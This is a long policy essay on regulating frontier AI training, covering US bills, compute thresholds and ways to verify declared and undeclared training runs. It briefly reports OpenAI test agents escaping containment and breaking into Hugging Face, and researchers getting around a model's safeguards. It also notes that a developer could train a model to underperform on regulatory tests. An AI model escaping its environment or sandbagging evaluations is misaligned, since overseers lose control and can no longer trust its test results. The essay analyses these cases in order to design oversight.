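Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. This duty of care could influence how a company trains its models, while the blocking power would apply only at release.

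The Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Developers without that ability could be fined up to $2 million a day, and those that disobeyed a shutdown order could be fined $20 million a day. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a federal cybersecurity agency would later decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A shutdown order could then apply to a model still in training if the agency included such models.

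Anthropic's draft gives officials the least freedom. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes this as a power over release and use. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. It points out that the standards are high and were written by a company the law would regulate.

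Officials had recently used a less suitable power on Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everybody until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. After that, Anthropic's wish for a judge and a written standard is understandable, even if it also suits the company's commercial interests.

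None of the four is close to becoming law. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no consensus on which core ideas a final law might contain.

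### When notice comes too late

Supporters of licensing reply that a government that learns about a run after it has begun may be unable to prevent the harm. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines are a good example. A developer that newly enters the middle tier has at least 90 days to publish its safety framework. If Larkfield entered that tier by starting its first frontier run, its framework would be due on about the day the run ended. Established developers would already have a framework, so the gap mainly affects newcomers, but they may also have the least experience of containing a dangerous model.

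The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best available test of this reply. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. One of the models involved was still unreleased, so a power to block releases would not have stopped it.

The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report its autonomous agent's attack on Hugging Face. The act counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical incident whether or not anyone is harmed, and the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. But a developer can report only what it has noticed. According to Roll Call, Hugging Face announced the attack first, and the agent then turned out to be OpenAI's.

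The emergency powers would have been harder to use. The Commerce Secretary, or a judge under Anthropic's draft, would have needed to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories caused harm on that scale. Because the test is risk rather than actual harm, the Secretary could have argued that agents able to break into one company might do much worse to the next, but OpenAI could reasonably have disputed this. Lieu's bill fits the incident better because it allows a shutdown order for loss of control alone, although officials would still have had to learn of the attack while it was happening.

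This supports part of the licensing camp's reply. Release rules and incident reports come too late for some dangers. But a containment law could have required better isolation without requiring a licence to train. Since the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has tried to add containment language to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

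Fable 5 was a different case because officials acted after the model had been released and was in use. Anthropic could still withdraw the model because the company ran it on computers that it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order at that point would have achieved very little.

Neither case involved the danger that Smith considers most urgent, a rival stealing the weights during training. Officials could learn of the theft from an incident report, but that wouldn't get the weights back. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent theft by requiring the larger developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect their weights, and the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for those frameworks. Those standards could be as strict as a licence's, but the checks would be timed differently. Under Belfield's regime, the regulator would examine the security before approving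 the run. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could inspect the very largest developers at any time, but those in the middle tier would face only one audit a year, and a 90-day run can start and finish between two audits.

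## Does training compute identify the systems that need control?

Belfield's licence, the EU's duties and MIRI's draft treaty have very different aims, but all three use training compute to decide which models they cover, though they disagree about the amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four name an amount above which they would ban training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Most supporters of thresholds want a quick way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. They don't claim that the number measures where danger begins, and the thousandfold spread makes that very unlikely.

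### Why regulators chose compute

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, makes the case for compute thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Its main practical argument is that a law can require security measures or a permit before training starts. By then the developer has had to settle the size of the model, gather the data and reserve the chips, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. This number is also harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a model is good at deceiving people. And because large runs are so expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

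Training compute can identify the systems that need control only if it is related to what a model can do, and on average the link is strong. A model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen falls smoothly as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Scores on that scale rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute came with about the same improvement.

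The link between training compute and capability is weaker for particular abilities, which are what regulators worry about. Early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Specialised scientific models can also be dangerous with very little compute. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design program, so that it searched for poisons, and in less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands. A threshold aimed at frontier language models would not cover a program like that.

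The Institute treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that any threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on risks that vary continuously.

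How much these flaws matter depends on what happens to a model above the compute threshold. If its developer only has to file a report, including a harmless model by mistake creates little burden. A licence requirement might delay the same model by months, and the MIRI treaty would forbid it. None of these rules would apply to a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Better models from smaller runs

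GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known counterexample to the idea that more capable models take more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding. The exact amounts are uncertain, but if the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

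The reason is what developers do after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Until 2024 they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Then they found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of refinement would give the same overall performance. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies from test to test.

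GPT-5 may turn out to be an exception. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time and couldn't yet apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and it expected GPT-6 to need more compute than either. It also thinks developing GPT-5, including all the experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is therefore stronger evidence against counting only the final training run than against using compute to identify the leading companies.

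Compute thresholds look worse over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scores 0.91 points above GPT-4 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. A developer using GPT-4's methods would have needed about 225 times GPT-4's compute to reach that score, based on their average rate of improvement with added compute. That rate comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, but even the family that gives the lowest estimate implies about 95 times GPT-4's compute.

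Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", lets a developer save even more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, since somebody has to train the teacher first.

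A model can also do better by computing for longer during use, for instance by writing out more reasoning or trying a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. These figures are illustrative, but Ansari is right that the European threshold and the revoked American one both ignore computation during use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around ever larger pre-training runs would stop working if progress came from reasoning instead.

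Supporters of thresholds have a partial answer, because the user has to supply this extra computation each time they use the system. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous results require a lot of it, perhaps only large clusters could provide it, and a government that monitors training would already be watching those clusters.

### How fast a threshold decays

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for any given capability over time. If that compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ *r*^t FLOP after *t* years. It will fall tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

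Most of the rates in this debate come from three studies. Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, based only on pre-training in models from 2012 to 2023. The *Rosetta Stone* paper gives a sixfold annual fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

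| Yearly fall | Source | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 14 months |

At $2 per chip-hour, a 10^26 FLOP training run on H100s costs about $140 million. A 10^25 FLOP run needs a tenth as many chips and costs $14 million. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the smaller run could match the larger one in little more than a year. A much smaller company could then afford the same capability, and it would no longer need a licence.

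All of these rates are very uncertain. The sixfold estimate comes from a simple equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of *k* was 0.168, so the yearly saving in compute was a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But *k* differed between the three Llama families. One family's value gives a fourfold saving and another's gives a 20-fold saving. Including statistical error widens the range to between no saving and a 50-fold saving. The calculation also leaves out distilled models.

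MIRI asked how fast other developers catch up after someone first reaches a given level of capability, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. For each level, it picked out every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one, then drew a line through them. Some lines rest on only two models, and the yearly reduction in compute ranges from twofold to about 30,000-fold. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

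A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable because of that spread, but made a similar forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The commenter predicted that a year later somebody would match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 13 times less.

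Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, estimates about 3.5. Epoch AI's review, whose writer worked on some of the earlier estimates, gives a guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. A tenfold fall takes 3.3 years at the low end of that range and seven months at the high end, so a regulator can't yet tell how long a threshold will last.

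Smaller developers may not get the full saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If most savings depend on scale, a fixed threshold becomes outdated more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But this is also weak evidence, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

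A regulator has to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same ability, whereas Belfield would raise it to cover only the frontier. Suppose the threshold rises 4.4-fold a year, in line with training compute, while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold. The best model that escapes the rules then improves each year as if its developer had 13 times as much compute. That is acceptable if danger comes only from the newest models, but not if a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, is dangerous whoever has it. Lowering the threshold also has a limit. Barnett notes that if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably be infeasible.

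### What counts towards the total

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, plans a smaller model and hopes to stay below a licence threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Work lost when the run failed and restarted | 0.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
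| Earlier experiments | 10 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The Institute for Law and AI says most published estimates count only the final pre-training run. On that basis Larkfield needs no licence, but it would need one under the European method, which adds fine-tuning and synthetic data. According to PPC Land, the European test is whether computation directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. That wording probably excludes the lost work and the experiments, which don't contribute to the finished weights. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, so a total that included them would measure the company more than the model.

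If a larger model wrote the synthetic data, it also isn't obvious whether to count the compute that trained that model. If that training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, counting it raises Larkfield's total, excluding the experiments, from 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU includes the original model's compute in a distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works well when one company makes both models, but a developer that collects answers from a competitor's model through an ordinary account may not know how much compute went into it.

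Developers can also stay below a threshold by combining several runs. The known methods Ansari lists include fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, and enlarging a small trained model and continuing to train it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In Epoch AI's GPT-4.5 illustration, refinement using a tenth as much compute as the pre-training made up for a tenfold cut in pre-training. A modification could therefore make a model far more capable while using well under a third of the original compute.

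### Alternatives that work before training

A rule that requires permission before training needs a measure that works before the model exists. Two of the five main alternatives to training compute are hard to use that early.

| Measure | Can a regulator apply it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Only to earlier or smaller models | The new model may differ from the forecast |
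| Developer spending | Yes | Misses developers who catch up cheaply |
| Total compute owned | Yes | Doesn't distinguish one run from another |
| A threshold revised by a regulator | Yes | Revisions may come too late |
| Controls on computation at the time of use | No | The model already exists, and someone may copy it |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. A regulator could test a developer's last model before approving the next one, or have the developer extrapolate from small models, as Larkfield did in its licence application. The Institute for Law and AI lists several problems with capability tests. There is no standard set of them, and it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. Under EU law, the Commission can also designate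 a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

The company-wide spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour is less affected by changes in training method. OpenAI was still spending heavily when it moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning, so such a test would have covered GPT-5. Tests based on the cost of a single run are less stable. SB 1047 would have covered a 10^26 FLOP model only if the compute cost more than $100 million. A run of that size costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, but it would be exempt if the price fell below about $1.42.

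Some treaty proposals limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. One in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second, which is about 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would need nearly eight years to reach the limit on runs, so in practice the speed limit is the main constraint. A limit on the chips a company owns would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of theirs, unless it also counted rented capacity.

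A regulator can keep the advantages of compute by revising the threshold, if it acts quickly enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a regular expert panel, and notes that the European Commission can change its threshold without full approval from Parliament. The Institute says the US Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. Even so, if compute needs fall 16-fold a year, a threshold that was right at one annual review will be 16 times too high at the next. Some researchers would instead define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as a price index adjusts for inflation. That requires an agreed rate of improvement, and estimates of it vary widely.

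Controls on how a model is used cover the computation that training thresholds don't count. Ansari assesses 20 of these controls and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove its built-in safeguards. These controls can supplement a training licence, but a regulator can't use them to decide which training runs to license.

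### What would settle the dispute

Both sides could check their claims against the same record. For each dangerous ability, researchers would note when a model above the threshold first showed it and how long a model below the threshold took to match it, if one ever did. If the gap was usually three years, licensing would give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare, but if it was six months, unlicensed developers could have the ability by the time a regulator finished reviewing the next application.

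Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. This is the best available figure, and it is discouraging for thresholds. But it concerns general ability, and small models may do better on well-known tests than in real use. A model that runs on a personal computer may also have taken a lot of compute to train, if its developer used a great deal of data. The critic's forecast about DeepSeek deals directly with training compute, but it too is about general ability.

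A proper comparison would give both models the same amount of computation per task and separate small models trained independently from those distilled from larger ones. If small models gain dangerous abilities only through distillation, controlling large training runs also delays the small models, so a threshold can still work. But if independent developers can produce those abilities without distillation, licensing large runs won't delay them.

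Researchers can't reliably use training compute to identify the systems that need control, because they often don't know how much compute went into the leading models. Requiring developers to report it would provide the missing figures, but the reporting threshold would have to be low enough to include models that are catching up with the leaders.

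## Can inspectors confirm that only authorised training took place?

After issuing a training licence, a regulator has to find out whether the declared run matched the licence and whether anyone carried out an undeclared run. Inspectors answer the first question mostly by checking the developer's own records. The second is harder because they have to show that no such run took place.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two checks for declared training runs and two for undeclared ones. For a declared run, inspectors confirm that the developer trained the model as it claims, and then that the model, data and code satisfy the rules. For undeclared runs, they account for the computing done in known data centres and make sure that no large data centres have been missed. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. Perfect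 records from Larkfield, the invented licence holder, would therefore give little assurance if it could own a second site that nobody had found.

The paper, most of whose authors work at RAND, covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A 10^26 FLOP run, which takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, fits that description. The smallest run that MIRI's draft treaty would ban is too small to be covered, because it takes only 325 H100s for the same time.

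### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early and detailed scheme for doing both tasks. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works like this:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, a chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only a piece of it.
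2. The firmware calculates a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed. It stores the hash where the owner can't alter it. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but an inspector can use it later to confirm that the owner has produced the right snapshot.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
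4. Inspectors examine a random sample of the owner's chips. They compare each serial number with a register of chip owners, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The developer has to match every hash to a transcript. To test a transcript, inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one and see whether they arrive close to the later one. They can't expect an exact match, because small variations in the hardware add up.
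6. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can see how much compute the run took and what data it used, test the finished model, and compare all this with the licence.

Inspectors would do the repeat training in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. They would learn whether the run complied without seeing the data or the weights, and developers would not hand over their transcripts.

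Larkfield's licensed run used 97,500 chips for 90 days, so each chip would have recorded about nine snapshots, or nearly 880,000 in all. If an inspector found a hash from day 40 that matched none of Larkfield's transcripts, it would indicate an undeclared run, which the company would have to explain. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but 1,000 H100s could repeat a thousandth of it in about nine days.

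Sampling works only if inspectors know which chips exist. Shavit would register chips at the factory and update the register whenever someone sold or destroyed one. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. As in Belfield's registry, the last holder of a missing chip would have to account for it.

### How many chips to examine

Suppose a share *x* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and each of them would reveal it when examined. If inspectors examine *s* chips at random, then

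chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*s*

If 1 per cent of the chips took part in the run, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the run. At that 1 per cent share, the chance is almost the same whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors have to examine more chips to have the same chance of finding it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and treats every chip as an H100.

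| Undeclared run | Chips to sample from | Share that took part | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, 32,500 chips | OpenAI's 1.74 million | 1.9% | about 160 |
| 10^26 FLOP, 32,500 chips | The world's 20 million | 0.16% | about 1,840 |
| 10^24 FLOP, 325 chips | The world's 20 million | 0.0016% | about 184,000 |

Lowering the limit a hundredfold makes the sample a hundred times larger. Inspectors could plausibly police a limit near the frontier this way, but a low limit like MIRI's would require a much larger inspection programme.

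Shavit makes slightly different assumptions. He wants a 90 per cent chance of discovering the run within 30 days of its end, and assumes that the developer spreads the work over a year. He also assumes that the chips run at their full theoretical speed, which is hardest for inspectors because the run then needs the fewest chips. A chip reveals the run only if it recorded a snapshot at the right time. With 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. Catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would require about 770 chip inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s.

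For the whole world, he assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The stock he assumed is about 50% larger than the actual stock at the end of 2025, so the estimate is not yet out of date, but it soon will be if chip production keeps growing. The 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, and is more realistic if owners bring their chips to a central site than if inspectors have to visit every data centre.

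The guarantee also applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run reaches the limit cannot prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Regulators can allow for this by planning inspections around half the legal limit, which doubles the sample they need.

### The unsolved parts

The sampling arithmetic is the soundest part of the scheme, but it depends on inspectors being able to learn what each chip did. That requires firmware that the owner can't disable and a reliable way to detect false transcripts.

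The transcript test comes from earlier research on proving who trained a model. Other researchers have since produced false transcripts that passed it, so Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists transcript checks among its proposals in 2026. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) develops a related method for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company logs the work in blocks, and the customer can have any block recomputed and compared with the log. Checking many blocks at once makes the method faster. But a company selling fine-tuning has far less to gain from deceiving its customer than a government has from hiding a frontier run, so success with fine-tuning would not show that the method works against governments.

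AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot easily detect whether a chip is training a neural network. Shavit concludes that owners would at first have to be allowed to leave some chips unmonitored. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips they monitored, which may be enough to check a declared run but not to rule out undeclared ones. Older chips without the necessary security features are another gap in monitoring.

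### Evidence that doesn't depend on the chip

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, so that inspectors still have something to go on if one fails. The layers are security features in the chip, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Cheaper methods, such as satellite images, would supplement them. The main methods compare as follows:

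| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | How a developer trained a declared model | Data, settings and weights, if the trusted cluster leaks | As research |
| Network taps | Whether declared work explains a data centre's traffic | Customers' messages and the model's answers, if the checking facility leaks | As designs |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is doing undeclared work | When jobs run, and possibly the model's design | In tests on single chips |
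| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | The size and location of a company's capacity | In part, as sales and export records |
| On-site inspection | Whether the listed chips are there and intact | Hardware, layout and security arrangements | Yes, in the nuclear industry |
| Satellite images and power-grid data | Where large sites are | Little that rivals can't already see | Yes |
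| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Yes, in other industries |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Potentially any secret | Yes |

Security features built into chips would give inspectors the clearest evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that those in current chips would withstand a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. If the features proved insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The pilot is a useful precedent for protecting secrets, but everyone involved wanted it to work, so it did not show whether the features would withstand a state trying to defeat them.

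Inspectors wouldn't need to trust the chip if they used separate monitoring devices. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors to existing hardware, though these can't show what a chip is calculating. Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop hardware that could satisfy rival states. The board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

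### A tap on every cable

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a network tap. A device on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world would calculate a hash of everything that passes. The owner would store the original messages, and the inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The owner would then have to produce the original messages in a secure facility and show that declared work accounts for them.

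The sampling formula applies here too. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total traffic, so the method stays practical even for a data centre that sends billions of messages.

The design also protects the owner, who can see every signal sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

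The tap is meant to stop the owner from sending the results of a secret training run out over the network, but it would not directly reveal the run itself. Because the tap covers only the network, somebody also has to guard the building. A stolen or secretly trained model is useful mainly to someone who can take it elsewhere, but an AI system that did its work inside the data centre could be dangerous without leaving.

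### Listening to the power supply

Cloud providers might recognise training with classifiers that learn from examples of it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electrical current of an H200 chip during its declared work, which was answering prompts and standing idle. His detector learned only from these recordings, with no examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything else.

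On the test day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is a very good result for a method that had never seen an example of training. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and did less than half an hour of active declared work, which is too little to rule out a false alarm rate as high as six an hour when the chip is busy.

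Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,700 an hour across 32,500 chips. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely at the same time. Kimpson used a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, so could not test this approach. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared. The detector raised alarms almost continuously when the chip ran ordinary but undeclared software, so a busy data centre would have to declare and record every kind of job it does.

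The most worrying result is that the monitor can fail without any sign of trouble if the original recordings are unreliable. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves.

Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured the same type of chip, point out that an outside probe needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. They also note that attackers have used similar physical measurements to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. A developer would therefore have good reason to ask who can see the recordings and how long they are kept.

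### Looking for undeclared data centres

Taps and sensors only help at sites that inspectors know about. To find other sites, inspectors can start with electricity use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, there were about 500 data centres in the world in 2023 with a capacity above 10 megawatts. A site with 32,500 H100s draws about 45 megawatts, so it would be one of a few hundred candidates, which inspectors could check one by one. A site with 325 chips draws less than half a megawatt, which is normal for a business.

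Satellite images and grid records can't show whether a large site holds AI chips, so investigators would use them to decide where to send inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

If a chip register let inspectors trace nearly every chip from the factory to its current owner, few chips would be available for an undeclared data centre. Inspectors would visit random samples of chips, and location checks built into the chips could help between visits. The register would be weakest for chips sold before it began, because their owners may have no duty or wish to report them.

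People are the other main source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting an illegal run, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. With 30 people, the chance would be 26 per cent. These figures only illustrate the effect of team size, because real colleagues don't decide independently and a government can choose loyal ones. Teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

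A regulator could make staff more likely to report unauthorised training by offering rewards and anonymity, and by having inspectors regularly meet employees in person. This needs no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies and interviews, as feasible within a year. Staff can also reveal attempts to interfere with the technical checks, which makes those checks more reliable. Baker and colleagues still say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because nobody knows how many people a violation would need or how loyal they would be.

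National intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and other countries then have to take its word. Under a treaty, a smaller state might have to rely on American and Chinese agencies watching each other.

### Countermeasures

Satellite searches and power records are most useful when a developer keeps its chips together. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that regulators can't safely assume all frontier-scale training will take place in large, visible clusters. He recommends four countermeasures: whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

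The first three methods work wherever the chips are. Employees know what they are working on, and a register records each change in a chip's ownership. Forensic accountants can compare a company's spending with what it has declared. The $1.3 billion needed to buy 32,500 H100s is difficult to leave out of audited accounts.

MIRI's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents measures only speed, but memory also restricts the size of model that a cluster can train. Adding the memory threshold to the registration rules would bring in more clusters, including some that have nothing to do with frontier training, and regulators would have to decide how much extra paperwork the wider coverage justifies.

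Regulators could also give other companies a reason to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation before an international inspector does, so failing to report one may be a sign that it is involved. They would also have suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment disclose their sales, so that investigators could look for buyers with no declared site.

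Inspectors also need a plan for ambiguous evidence, because most alarms will have innocent explanations. They could first ask the owner to explain, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring, and finally require a temporary shutdown. Starting with questions spares honest companies the heavy costs of a needless shutdown, but inspectors must be able to go further if they are to deter violations.

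Training a model to a given capability takes fewer chips each year, so Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of capability. They would use inspections to monitor the frontier and give governments time to prepare defences before the newest abilities spread. That is a realistic aim for a licensing system whose threshold rises with the frontier, but a permanent ban would need much more.

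### A blind trial

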